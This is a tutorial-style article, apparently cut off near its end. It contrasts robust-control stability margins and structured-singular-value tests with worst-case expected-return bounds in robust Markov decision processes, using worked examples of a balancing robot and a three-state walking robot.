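# Stability margins and expected-return bounds: what each guarantee says about a controller's safety

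## What do the two guarantees promise?

Control theory studies how to keep a physical system where it should be by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule for choosing actions by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its score. Designers in both fields work from a model of the system that is always somewhat wrong, so both fields have a branch with "robust" in its name. In robust control, engineers prove that a system stays stable for every model in a stated set. In robust reinforcement learning, researchers prove that the average score stays above some number for every model in a stated set. These guarantees sound nearly alike, and the difference is easiest to see in a system small enough to work out by hand.

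### A loop with one number in it

Picture a self-balancing robot, simplified until a single number x(t) describes it: its lean from upright at step t. The lean changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is the motor command, b is the strength with which the motor acts, and w(t) is a push from outside, such as a gust of wind. The number a describes the robot left to itself. If a = 1.2, the lean grows by a fifth at every step. The simplest sensible command pushes back in proportion to the lean, u(t) = −k·x(t), and putting that into the first equation gives

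x(t+1) = (a − bk)·x(t) + w(t)

Without pushes, each step multiplies the lean by a − bk, so after t steps the lean is (a − bk)^t times its starting value. It shrinks to zero exactly when |a − bk| is below 1. If a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 0.7, the factor is 0.5, and a lean of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1. With k = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, and the robot falls slowly. With k = 2.5 the factor is −1.3, so the motor overcorrects and the robot swings to the other side and further out each time. For these values of a and b, the lean shrinks to zero for any k between 0.2 and 2.2.

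Engineers call the robot the plant and the rule u = −k·x the controller. Connected so that each drives the other, the two form the closed loop. In reinforcement learning, the plant is called the environment and the controller is called the policy. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) translates between the two vocabularies term by term, with the reward as the negative of the control engineer's cost.

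The designer chose k using the nominal model, a = 1.2 and b = 1, but nobody knows the true values exactly. Suppose the designer is confident only that a lies between 1.0 and 1.4 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. All those pairs make up the uncertainty set. Schuster (2023) describes writing down this set as a way to "clarify what we know about what we don't know", and makes it the first step of the procedure he teaches in *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*.

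We also choose a reward of −x(t)² at each step, which is zero when the robot is upright and negative when it leans. Practical rewards usually penalize motor effort as well. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, here 0.9. This discount can be interpreted as a one-in-ten chance that the run ends at each step.

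*Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the practical reason for discounting future costs. If random pushes keep arriving, the robot never settles at exactly zero, so the undiscounted sum of costs over unlimited time is infinite whatever the controller. Discounting makes the sum finite. The other common remedy is to average the cost per step, which also gives a finite value.

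### Disturbances and model errors

Two quite different things can go wrong with the robot. Someone can push it, or the robot can differ from its model.

A push is a disturbance. It adds to w and leaves a − bk alone. With the nominal numbers, a constant push of 1 drives the lean to 2 and holds it there, and a constant push of 1,000 drives it to 2,000. That is a terrible lean, but once the push stops, the lean halves at every step as before. No disturbance can make this loop unstable. (The equation is linear, which a real robot is not: push one hard enough and its motor runs out of strength.)

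A model error changes a or b. If the motor wears out and b drops to 0.2, far outside the set above, the factor becomes 1.2 − 0.14 = 1.06. Any initial lean, however small, then grows tenfold in about 40 steps, even with no push.

The error in the second case acts like an extra push that grows as the robot tips, so no limit fixed in advance on the size of w can cover it. If the true values are 1.2 + Δa and 1 + Δb, the robot moves as the nominal model would under an additional push of Δa·x + Δb·u, which is proportional to the lean. *Robust Performance Guarantees for System Level Synthesis* (2019) includes both the error and the disturbance in a single plant equation, where the errors multiply the state and the input, and the disturbance is a separate term.

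A model can omit part of a system's behavior as well as have inaccurate parameters. In *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese design a controller for a motor-driven beam using a model that treats the beam as rigid. The controller performs very well on that model, moving the beam to its target within a fraction of a second. Real beams bend, and when the model includes the bending, the same controller makes the loop unstable. A replacement controller keeps the loop stable for a set of plants that includes the bending beam, but it is far slower.

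### The two guarantees, written out

For the robot, the robust-control guarantee reads: for every (a, b) in the uncertainty set, the loop is stable and its gain is at most g. In symbols, for every such pair,

|a − bk| < 1, and Σ x(t)² ≤ g²·Σ w(t)²

where the robot starts upright and w is any disturbance whose squares have a finite sum (its "energy"). So g limits how much the loop can amplify what comes in from outside. The two halves have separate names. Adams, Dahdah and Forbes (2025), in *dkpy*, the description of a software package for designing such controllers, use "robust stability" for stability across the whole set and "robust performance" for meeting the gain limit across the whole set. Ball, Fang and colleagues (2008), in *Equivalence of robust stabilization and robust performance via feedback*, put stability inside the definition of robust performance, which is how the guarantee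 appears here.

With k = 0.7, a − bk ranges over the set from 1.0 − 0.84 = 0.16 to 1.4 − 0.56 = 0.84. This is always below 1, so the loop is stable for every plant in the set. The loop's gain is 1/(1 − |a − bk|), which is 2 for the nominal model and 6.25 for the least favourable plant, so g = 6.25. Quoting the nominal gain of 2 with a proof of stability for the whole set would be a weaker claim than bounding the gain by 6.25 for every plant. Adams and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because good performance on the nominal model plus stability everywhere does not guarantee good performance everywhere.

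(Larger systems have several gains, depending on how one measures a signal. Scherer, in *Theory of Robust Control*, distinguishes the gain in energy from the gain in peak size. The two numbers generally differ, although for linear systems with fixed coefficients one is finite exactly when the other is. For the robot they coincide. The energy gain is what control engineers call the H-infinity norm, and the amount of model error a loop tolerates before it goes unstable is its stability margin.)

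The reinforcement-learning guarantee reads: for every model in the set, the expected return is at least c. In symbols, for every model P in the set,

E_P[ Σ γ^t·r(t) ] ≥ c

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E_P is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce under P. This is the form in Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes. A Markov decision process is a model that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each next state, and it becomes robust when those probabilities are known only to lie in a set. Such a set might come from data: estimate each probability from past observations and admit every value within some distance of the estimate. The largest c for which the statement holds is the policy's robust value.

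Calculating c for the robot requires probabilities for the pushes, so suppose a fair coin decides each one, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The pushes average zero and are independent of the lean, so the expected squared lean at the next step is (a − bk)² times the present one, plus 1. Summing with γ = 0.9 from an upright start gives an expected discounted cost of 9/(1 − 0.9·(a − bk)²). The cost is 11.6 for the nominal model and 24.7 for the least favourable plant, so c is −24.7.

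The robust-control statement treats plants and pushes separately, covering a set of plants and all push signals. A transition model P combines the two. For the robot, P is "the next lean is a·x + b·u plus or minus 1, with equal chances", and changing a, b or the odds gives a different P. This notation therefore doesn't distinguish disturbance from model error, although the loop's stability depended on that distinction.

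As stated here, both guarantees concern a plant that is unknown but fixed, and both hold only if that plant belongs to the set. A designer can make this more likely by choosing a larger set, but Dahleh and colleagues note that their methods treat every member as a possible plant, so members that could never occur make the design more conservative than it needs to be.

### Where they differ

A stability guarantee covers every trajectory. For any plant in the set and any initial lean, the robot returns to upright if nothing pushes it. If it starts upright and no push exceeds 1, it never leans beyond 6.25, because a lean of 6.25 can become at most 0.84 × 6.25 + 1 = 6.25. A bound on expected return constrains only an average, which very different behaviours can produce. An average cost of 24.7 fits a robot that wobbles a little on every run, but also one that stands perfectly still on 99 runs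 out of 100 and has a cost of 2,470 on the other.

The robust-control guarantee also requires no probabilities for the pushes. It covers every admissible signal, including the one an enemy who knew everything about the robot would choose. Tedrake argues that this is often the more practical kind of claim, since it is easier to promise that a drone will not crash while gusts peak below 35 mph than to specify the probability of every gust. He is equally clear that the guarantee is pessimistic. In the least favourable plant, pushes of size 1 that always come from the same side drive the robot's lean towards 6.25, while pushes of the same size with signs set by coin toss produce a typical (root-mean-square) lean of 1.84. An average over runs reflects the second figure, and someone who trusts that the signs are random has good reason to prefer the average.

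The stability guarantee covers all future time, while the expected return gives little or no weight to what happens late. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward at step 50 has a weight of about 0.005, and all the steps from 50 onwards together have about half a percent of the total weight. With a finite horizon, the other common set-up, the return excludes everything after the last step.

### Two meanings of "worst-case return"

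In Grand-Clément, as in most work on robust Markov decision processes, "worst-case return" means the lowest expected return over the models in the set. Because this is an expected value, good runs still offset bad ones within the worst model. The phrase can also mean the lowest return of any single run, so it makes the second guarantee sound closer to the first than it is.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify both guarantees under the "worst-case criterion" and distinguish them by whether the uncertainty comes from chance within a known model or from not knowing which model is right. Their terminology can confuse readers because they define "return" as an expected sum. Grand-Clément notes that the discounted sum along a run is random and only its expectation is a fixed number.

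For the robot, the gap is easy to compute. In the worst single run, every toss comes up heads and the pushes never stop. An endless sequence of heads has probability zero, but any finite sequence has positive probability, and a long enough one brings the cost arbitrarily close to the limit.

| Discounted cost, starting upright | Average over runs | Worst single run |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model (a = 1.2, b = 1) | 11.6 | 30.6 |
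| Least favourable model (a = 1.4, b = 0.8) | 24.7 | 177.5 |

The robust value corresponds to the 24.7 figure. Treating it as a lower bound on the return of every run would be wrong by a factor of seven.

The choice of meaning can also change which policy is preferred. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Heger from 1994 with two policies and fully known probabilities. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ, so the first is better by 1 on average. On its worst run, however, the first policy gets only 44 + 2γ, while the second still gets 310 + 2γ. Robustness over an uncertainty set does not account for this difference. Because the probabilities are known, the set contains only one model, so the lowest expected return is just the expected return and the first policy is preferred.

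The two meanings coincide if the set is large enough. If the robot's uncertainty set includes a coin with heads on both sides, the lowest expected return over the set is −177.5, the return of the worst single run. There are also intermediate cases. Grand-Clément shows that the average return over the worst tenth of runs equals the lowest expected return over all reweightings that make no run more than ten times as likely.

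## How does robust control certify stability for a whole set of plants?

Checking the robot took one line of arithmetic because its closed loop had a single factor, a − bk, and only two numbers were uncertain. A helicopter model can have more than twenty state variables, and a useful uncertainty set must also include plants with vibrations and delays that the model omits, so checking a list of parameters isn't enough. Robust control compares the largest model error the designer thinks is possible with the largest error the nominal loop can tolerate while remaining stable. If the loop can tolerate more error than the designer allows for, the controller stabilizes every plant in the set.

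A less forgiving robot might have a = 2 and b = 1, with k = 1.5 for its controller. Its lean would double at every step without the controller, but with it each step multiplies the lean by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Control engineers call this factor the closed-loop pole. Larger systems have several poles, some of them complex, and a loop that runs in steps is stable when all its poles have magnitude below 1.

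### Gain, phase and delay margins

If the motor delivers f times the commanded force, the pole becomes 2 − 1.5f, which lies between −1 and 1 as long as f is between 0.667 and 2. Those two limits are the gain margin, which engineers usually quote in decibels, 20·log₁₀(f). This loop tolerates an increase of 6 dB but a decrease of only 3.5 dB. Too little force is dangerous here because the robot falls over without feedback. For a plant that is stable by itself, often only the upper limit matters.

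The motor can also respond late. For an oscillating command, the delay is a phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the response trails the command. A lag of φ multiplies the command by e^(−jφ), where j is the square root of −1. The pole is then 2 − 1.5e^(−jφ), and its squared magnitude is 6.25 − 6·cos φ. This reaches 1 when cos φ = 0.875, so the phase margin is 29 degrees.

At that limit the lean oscillates by itself, advancing 46.6 degrees of its cycle per step. A pure delay that produces a 29-degree lag at this frequency lasts 29/46.6 = 0.62 of a step, which is the delay margin. A whole step of delay exceeds this margin, and direct calculation confirms that it makes the robot unstable. If the controller acts on the previous lean, then x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 1.5x(t−1), and a robot that has been leaning by 1 goes to 0.5, −0.5, −1.75 and −2.75, in growing swings.

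Each of these margins changes one thing and holds the rest at nominal. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, give an example of what this can miss. In one of their loops the gain alone can rise 3.6-fold, or the phase alone can lag by 29.1 degrees, before stability is lost. A gain increase of 23% together with a lag of 23 degrees is enough to destabilise the same loop. They warn that automated design can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to such combinations. (Minimising an expected cost offers no protection either, as a famous counterexample about LQG controllers shows.)

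The disk margin covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Here f is a complex number whose magnitude is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase, and the margin is given by the largest disk of values around f = 1 for which the loop stays stable. The disk need not be centred on 1, and Seiler and colleagues recommend a balanced disk, which lets the gain rise and fall by the same factor, when the designer knows little about which way the gain will err. For the robot, the balanced disk runs from 0.667 to 1.5 in gain and allows a lag of 22.6 degrees at nominal gain. Both ranges are narrower than the classical ones, but the loop stays stable under any combination of gain and phase changes inside the disk.

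### The margins that flight-control standards require

Piloted aircraft usually need 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin. Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues (2009) trace this requirement to the US military specification MIL-F-9490D and its successor, SAE AS94900, in *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance*. Engineers must meet it at the most critical configuration and flight condition, but the margins may fall by up to half when they evaluate large uncertainties in the aircraft's response. The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) also refers designers of new aircraft to SAE AS94900. The robot would not meet the usual requirement, since it has 29 degrees of phase margin and 3.5 dB of gain margin on the low side.

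For launch vehicles, NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations*, a 2022 bulletin, gives best-practice margins of 6 dB and 30 degrees for the rigid body on the nominal model, and 3 dB and 20 degrees when engineers vary the model's parameters. For bending modes that the controller suppresses by keeping the gain low, the nominal margin is 12 dB.

A controller with higher gain rejects gusts better but generally leaves less stability margin. Mansur and colleagues tested this trade-off on a Black Hawk research helicopter. Two pilots flew one design that met the standard and another with relaxed margins and stronger disturbance rejection. The pilots found the first more natural and predictable, while the second felt nervous and made them overcontrol slightly. Two pilots provide thin evidence for any particular margin value, but the result suggests that margins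 affect how an aircraft feels well before it becomes unstable.

The same tests show how far a calculated margin can be from the real one. In roll, the model predicted a gain margin of 7.3 dB and flight data gave 7.0 dB. In yaw, the model predicted 13.2 dB, but the aircraft had 5.5 dB. The yaw prediction was wrong because the model lacked one of the aircraft's dynamic modes. So a margin calculated on the nominal model is partly an allowance for errors in the calculation itself.

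### The small-gain theorem

Gain and phase changes are still rather special errors. To cover nearly anything that could happen at the motor, let the force be u + v, where v = Δu is the error's contribution and Δ is any stable system, possibly with dynamics of its own. The robot then obeys

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + v(t), with u(t) = −1.5·x(t)

This splits the loop into two parts. The error turns the command u into an extra force v, and the nominal closed loop turns v back into a command. Stability depends on what happens to a signal as it passes repeatedly through both parts.

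We can measure how strongly the nominal loop responds by applying an oscillating force v. We write the oscillation as powers of a complex number z of magnitude 1, so that moving one step ahead multiplies it by z. The first equation becomes (z − 0.5)·x = v, and the ratio of u to v, called a transfer function, is −1.5/(z − 0.5). The minus sign reflects only the direction of the feedback and doesn't affect any of the sizes below. The gain, which is the size of this ratio, is 3 for a constant force (z = 1), so a steady v of 1 holds the lean at 2 and the command at −3. The gain is only 1 for a force that alternates in sign at every step (z = −1).

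No frequency gives more than 3, so 3 is the H-infinity norm of this transfer function. The same number bounds the response to any other signal of finite energy: Σ u(t)² ≤ 3²·Σ v(t)². Such a signal is a mixture of oscillations whose energies add up, and the loop multiplies the amplitude of each by at most 3, and so its energy by at most 9. (The norm also has a reading as a game between controller and disturbance, which matters for bounds on cost.)

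The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, applies to any two stable systems connected in a loop. If the product of their gains is below 1, the loop is stable. The robot's loop therefore stays stable for every motor error with gain below 1/3.

The proof is short. Let an outside signal e enter the loop, and let ‖u‖ be the square root of the energy of u up to some time T. If the error's gain is at most d, then ‖v‖ ≤ d·‖u‖. The nominal loop gives ‖u‖ ≤ 3·‖v‖ + ‖e‖. Together,

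‖u‖ ≤ 3d·‖u‖ + ‖e‖, and so ‖u‖ ≤ ‖e‖/(1 − 3d) whenever 3d < 1

With d = 0.2, the command is at most 2.5 times the size of the incoming signal. Measuring signals only up to a finite time T guarantees that ‖u‖ is finite, which the argument would otherwise have to assume. The bound is the same for every T, so it holds for all time.

The proof depends only on the gain of the error Δ, so Δ may have memory, be nonlinear or vary over time. One calculation can therefore cover plants that no one has modeled explicitly.

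Seiler and colleagues use another argument for linear errors that don't change over time, and it also shows when the limit is exact. Suppose we scale the error up gradually from zero. The closed-loop poles move continuously, so one must reach the boundary of the stable region before the loop can become unstable. This boundary is the imaginary axis in their continuous-time version and the unit circle for the robot. A pole on the boundary means that some oscillation passes through the error and the nominal loop and returns unchanged, so the product of the two transfer functions is 1 at that frequency. If the product of their gains is below 1 at every frequency, no pole can reach the boundary and the loop stays stable.

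The limit of 1/3 is the best possible for errors judged by size alone, because an error of exactly that size can keep the robot's lean from shrinking. At the frequency where the nominal loop's transfer function peaks in magnitude, an error equal to its reciprocal makes their product exactly 1. The robot's peak is at z = 1, where the transfer function is −3, so this error is the constant −1/3. It corresponds to a motor at two-thirds strength, which puts the pole at 2 − 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. A lean of 8 then stays at 8 forever, and it grows if the motor is any weaker.

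The test uses only the size of an error, so some harmless errors fail it. A motor that is 90% too strong leaves the loop stable (the pole is then −0.85), but it fails the test because an error of the same size in the other direction would make the loop unstable. A designer who knows that the motor can only be too strong loses most of the real tolerance by using this test.

The test is less conservative if we know how the model's error depends on frequency. We can then apply it separately at each frequency, where the nominal loop's gain times the largest expected error must be below 1. The robot tolerates a relative error of a third at low frequencies and nearly 100% at the highest. This usually suits real models. For example, Seiler and colleagues plot measured responses of many hard disk drives against a simple design model, which is accurate at low frequencies and increasingly wrong at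 high ones.

### What structure buys

Most plants have more than one place where the model may be wrong. Testing these places one at a time can mislead badly, as Seiler and colleagues show with a simplified spinning satellite that has two control inputs. Either input tolerates any positive gain while the other stays at its nominal gain. But if the first gain drops to 0.9 while the second rises to 1.1, the satellite becomes unstable.

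The algebra explains why. Write the two gains as 1 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. The satellite's closed-loop poles are the roots of

s² + (2 + ε₁ + ε₂)·s + (1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 101·ε₁ε₂)

and the loop is stable exactly when both coefficients are positive. If either error is zero, the product ε₁ε₂ vanishes and nothing dramatic happens. If the errors are −0.1 and 0.1, the last coefficient is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01. The product carries a weight of 101, and a test of one input at a time never sees it. When both gains vary independently, the safe range shrinks to between 0.905 and 1.105.

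To handle many errors at once, engineers collect them into one block, Δ, and put everything they know about the system into another, M. The small-gain theorem applies to this pair, but it treats Δ as a single unknown system in which any output may depend on any input. This is far too pessimistic when the errors belong to separate components, such as a worn motor and a miscalibrated sensor, which usually exchange no signals beyond those modeled in M.

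A loop with two signals shows how much this can matter. Let M be the matrix [[0, 10], [0.001, 0]] with one step of delay, and let the errors be two separate numbers δ₁ and δ₂, so that Δ is diagonal:

p₁(t+1) = 10·δ₂·p₂(t)
p₂(t+1) = 0.001·δ₁·p₁(t)

The gain of M is 10, so the small-gain test allows errors of size below 0.1. Yet after two steps, p₁ is 0.01·δ₁δ₂ times what it was, so it dies away as long as the product δ₁δ₂ has magnitude below 100. This holds whenever both errors are below 10 in size, a limit 100 times larger than the small-gain test allows.

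That answer is correct for a different set of plants, where the error can feed a signal from one channel into the other, which a diagonal Δ cannot do. For example, an error that multiplies p₁ by 0.1 and feeds it into the second channel of M gives p₁(t+1) = 10 × 0.1·p₁(t), so p₁ never decays.

The structured singular value, written μ, measures the tolerance with the structure taken into account. For a matrix M and a stated structure,

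μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with that structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

and μ(M) = 0 if no such Δ exists. The determinant is zero exactly when some signal can circulate through M and Δ and come back unchanged. In the example it equals 1 − 0.01·δ₁δ₂ at zero frequency, and the smallest errors that make it vanish are δ₁ = δ₂ = 10, so μ = 0.1.

For a dynamic system, M is a different matrix at each frequency, so the test uses the largest μ over all frequencies. If M is stable, the loop is stable for every Δ of the stated structure whose size is below 1/(largest μ). The proof is again that a pole must reach the boundary before it can cross. For fixed linear errors whose gain and phase are free, the test is also exact, because some permitted error of exactly that size destabilises the loop at the peak frequency. John Doyle and Michael Safonov introduced μ independently, according to *Bounded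 Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014). With no structure imposed on Δ, μ is the ordinary gain of the matrix, as *Rigidity of the structured singular value and applications* (2026) notes, and the test reduces to the small-gain condition.

Flight data suggest that the benefit is real but often much smaller than a factor of 100. Burken (1992), in *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems*, measured the margins of NASA's X-29A, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, by sending oscillating commands to its ailerons and rudder. At Mach 0.7 and 30,000 feet, the data implied that the gains in both paths could rise together by 11.5 dB or fall together by 4.8 dB. The prediction that accounted for structure was close to these values. The prediction that ignored structure gave about 8.5 dB and 4 dB, which is cautious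 but hardly misleading. Burken notes that the X-29A's two channels were of similar scale, and that structure makes more difference when channels differ by orders of magnitude, as the entries 10 and 0.001 do above.

### Performance as one more error

The robust-control guarantee also limits the loop's gain from disturbance to response to g for every plant in the set. Engineers can check this limit with the same μ test by adding one block to Δ. The block represents a fictitious error, with gain at most 1/g, that feeds the response back in as the disturbance. If the loop's true gain is below g, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop stays stable whatever the fictitious error is. If the true gain exceeds g, some fictitious error of the permitted size destabilises the loop. So the loop meets its gain limit for every plant in the set when it is stable for every combination of real and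 fictitious errors.

For the robot, let the motor error δ have size up to d, and let w be a push that adds directly to the lean. The fictitious error sets w = δ_p·x, with δ_p no larger than 1/g, so the pole becomes 0.5 − 1.5δ + δ_p. Its largest value is 0.5 + 1.5d + 1/g, which is below 1 when 1/g < 0.5 − 1.5d. If d = 0.2, any g above 5 works. The direct calculation gives the same threshold, because the worst motor error puts the pole at 0.8, and a loop with that pole has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

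| Largest motor error (d) | Largest gain from push to lean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| approaching 1/3 | grows without limit |

At d = 0.3, every plant in the set is stable, but in the worst one a steady push of 1 holds the lean at 20, ten times the lean of the nominal plant.

*Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) applies both tests to a drone that changes between hovering and winged flight, with an uncertainty set that includes actuator faults. The conditions hold over much of the flight range but fail at design points at or near hover. The guarantee does not cover those points, although the drone will not necessarily crash there. *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (2025) extends the same tests from finite-dimensional systems, for which μ was developed,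 to systems described by partial integral equations.

### Why engineers compute bounds instead of μ

Computing μ requires finding the smallest permitted Δ that makes a determinant zero, which is NP-hard in general. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) outlines the proof, which turns any quadratic programming problem into the calculation of μ for a suitable matrix. A fast method that always gave the exact μ would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

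So engineers compute upper and lower bounds on μ. The upper bound comes from changing units. If Δ is diagonal, measuring p₁ and p₂ in different units changes the entries of M but not δ₁ or δ₂. Multiplying the first row by 0.01 and the first column by 100 turns [[0, 10], [0.001, 0]] into [[0, 0.1], [0.1, 0]], whose gain is 0.1. In these units, the small-gain test allows errors of size below 10, which is the correct limit. Finding the best units is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve efficiently, and the resulting gain is never below μ.

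Algorithms find a lower bound on μ by searching for a destabilising error. If they find one, μ is at least the reciprocal of its size. *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* (2015) gives a simple lower bound of this kind, the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue of M, which is also 0.1 in the example.

*A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016) explains that the upper bound on the structured singular value can guarantee stability, while the lower bound can show instability and often supplies an error that causes it. An engineer can put that error into a detailed simulation to see its effect. When the bounds are far apart, the analysis may neither certify a loop as stable nor show that it is fragile.

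The upper bound is sometimes exact. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) notes that this is known for up to three separate complex error blocks, and proves it for up to five when M is a real matrix. MATLAB's Robust Control Toolbox, which earlier studies relied on, could not handle one full block of errors appearing in several places, so *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (2022) develops algorithms for both bounds in that case.

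The theorem concerns the peak over all frequencies, but as Adams and colleagues describe, engineers in practice evaluate the upper bound on a finite grid, which is a further approximation. The grid can miss the narrow peak of a lightly damped vibration. For example, if a pole has magnitude 0.999, its contribution to the gain is about fifty times smaller only 0.05 radians per step away from the peak. The upper bound is therefore a proof only at the frequencies where it is computed, and between them the certificate depends on the grid being fine enough.

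### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

The definition of μ assumes that the error does not change while the loop runs. This assumption can decide the verdict, as a second pair of equations shows:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9·(1 + δ)·x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.9·(1 − δ)·x₁(t)

δ is a real number from −1 to 1. If it stays fixed, two steps multiply each state by 0.81·(1 − δ²), which is never more than 0.81, so every plant in the set is stable. A μ test for a fixed real parameter confirms this. If δ instead alternates between 1 and −1, starting with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first step gives x₁ = 1.8 and the second gives x₂ = 3.24. The state more than triples every two steps, even though the plant is stable when δ is fixed at either value.

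The small-gain test does not have this weakness, because its proof does not assume a fixed error. The upper bound also avoids it if the same change of units works at every frequency. The bound is then the small-gain theorem applied in better units, and it holds however fast the errors vary. The matrix with entries 10 and 0.001 meets this condition, so errors below 10 remain safe even if they change at every step. When each frequency needs different units, the proof no longer covers rapidly changing errors. This is because a frequency-dependent change of units is a filter, and filtering a signal before a time-varying gain gives a different result from filtering it afterwards.

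*Distributed Robust Control for Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2022) bases its designs on rescaled tests of this kind, which hold for separate errors that may be nonlinear and vary in time. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* reports the argument that this makes the upper bound physically more meaningful than μ, because real errors always vary somewhat. This argument has considerable merit, since motors heat up and fuel tanks empty. An engineer who can compute only the upper bound may therefore be getting the more useful number. For a manufacturing tolerance that really is constant, though, using the bound still sacrifices some performance.

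### What else the certificate assumes

A tolerance applies only to errors at a particular place in the loop. The robot withstands any error of up to a third at the motor, but a 25% increase in a, to 2.5, already puts the pole at 1. Errors of 15% in both places are also enough to destabilize it, since a = 2.3 and a motor at 85% strength put the pole at 2.3 − 1.275 = 1.025. A tolerance of 33% model error therefore doesn't show that this robot is safe unless the error acts only at the motor.

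The tests apply only if the nominal loop is linear and stable. Real plants are nearly linear only around an operating point, and the calculations leave out limits such as a motor's maximum force. Seiler and colleagues mention a more general framework, integral quadratic constraints, that can assess the effect of nonlinearities. NASA's engineers compute margins for a sequence of constant-parameter linear models along the rocket's ascent and also run detailed nonlinear simulations of the flight. The bulletin advises that even both methods together may not be enough where propellant sloshes in a tank without baffles.

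## How does a robust Markov decision process bound the return?

The small-gain and μ tests calculate how much model error a given loop can tolerate. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies how wrong the model may be and calculates the robust value from the first section, which is the lowest expected return that such an error can cause. Researchers usually calculate it in a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), where each possible model is a transition law that gives the probabilities of the next state.

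### A robot with three states

Suppose a walking robot is steady, stumbling or down. It earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls and 0 afterwards, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that never falls has a discounted return of 10. A steady robot stumbles with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The policy then chooses a gentle correction, which fails with a probability between 0 and 0.2, or a hard one, which fails with a probability between 0.08 and 0.1. A successful correction makes the robot steady again, and a failed one leaves it down permanently.

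For the hard correction, the least favourable law has a stumbling probability of 0.2 and a failure probability of 0.1. The expected returns v then satisfy

v(steady) = 1 + 0.9·[0.8·v(steady) + 0.2·v(stumbling)]
v(stumbling) = 1 + 0.9·0.9·v(steady)

which gives v(steady) = 8.79 and v(stumbling) = 8.12. The nominal model has a stumbling probability of 0.15 and failure probabilities of 0.05 (gentle) and 0.09 (hard).

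| Expected return from steady | Nominal model | Least favourable law |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle correction | 9.49 | 7.85 |
| Hard correction | 9.12 | 8.79 |

A designer who trusts the nominal model would choose the gentle correction, but the hard correction has the higher robust value because its failure rate is known much more precisely.

### The robust Bellman equation

Finding the least favourable law was easy here because each probability could take its worst value without affecting the others. Researchers describe the minimum over the set as the work of an opponent, "nature", who picks the law that gives the policy its lowest expected return. The set is sa-rectangular if nature can choose the law separately for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if nature can choose separately for each state, but the laws for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

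With an sa-rectangular set, the best robust value v satisfies the robust Bellman equation at every state s:

v(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s')·v(s') }

Here r(s, a) is the reward, P(s, a) is the set of transition laws allowed for that state and action, and the sum is the average value of the next state s'. The equation breaks a problem about whole runs into one-step problems. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum is over the probabilities of choosing each action, because the best policy may need to randomise.

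Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published this theory in 2005. Grand-Clément credits them with the present form of the sa-rectangular model but traces the first work on robust MDPs to 1973.

Discounting ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses, v and w, differ by at most D at every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most D, whichever law applies. Taking the minimum over laws and the maximum over actions cannot increase this bound, and multiplying by γ reduces it to γD. If v and w both solved the equation, their largest difference D would therefore satisfy D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0.

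The same argument gives a way to calculate v. We put any guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. For the walking robot, starting from zero, the estimates of v(steady) are 1, 1.9, 2.69 and so on. The error falls by at least a tenth each time, so after 50 rounds the estimate is within 0.05 of 8.79. With γ = 1 the argument fails, because the difference need not shrink.

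### What is lost without rectangularity

Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular. In the balancing robot of the first section, the same unknown a and b apply at every lean, so the motor cannot have one strength at a lean of 1 and another at a lean of 5. The Bellman equation minimises at each state separately, without this constraint, and so in effect replaces the uncertainty set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

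For the balancing robot, the robust value is −24.7 either way, because the plant with a = 1.4 and b = 0.8 is the least favourable at every lean. The difference can be large, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. A system has two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One law always sends it to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the two. If nature must use the same mixture in both states, the worst it can do is make the system stay put about half the time, so with γ = 0.99 the lowest expected return is 50 out of a possible 100. The Bellman equation gives 0, because it lets nature use the second law in the first state and the first law in the second.

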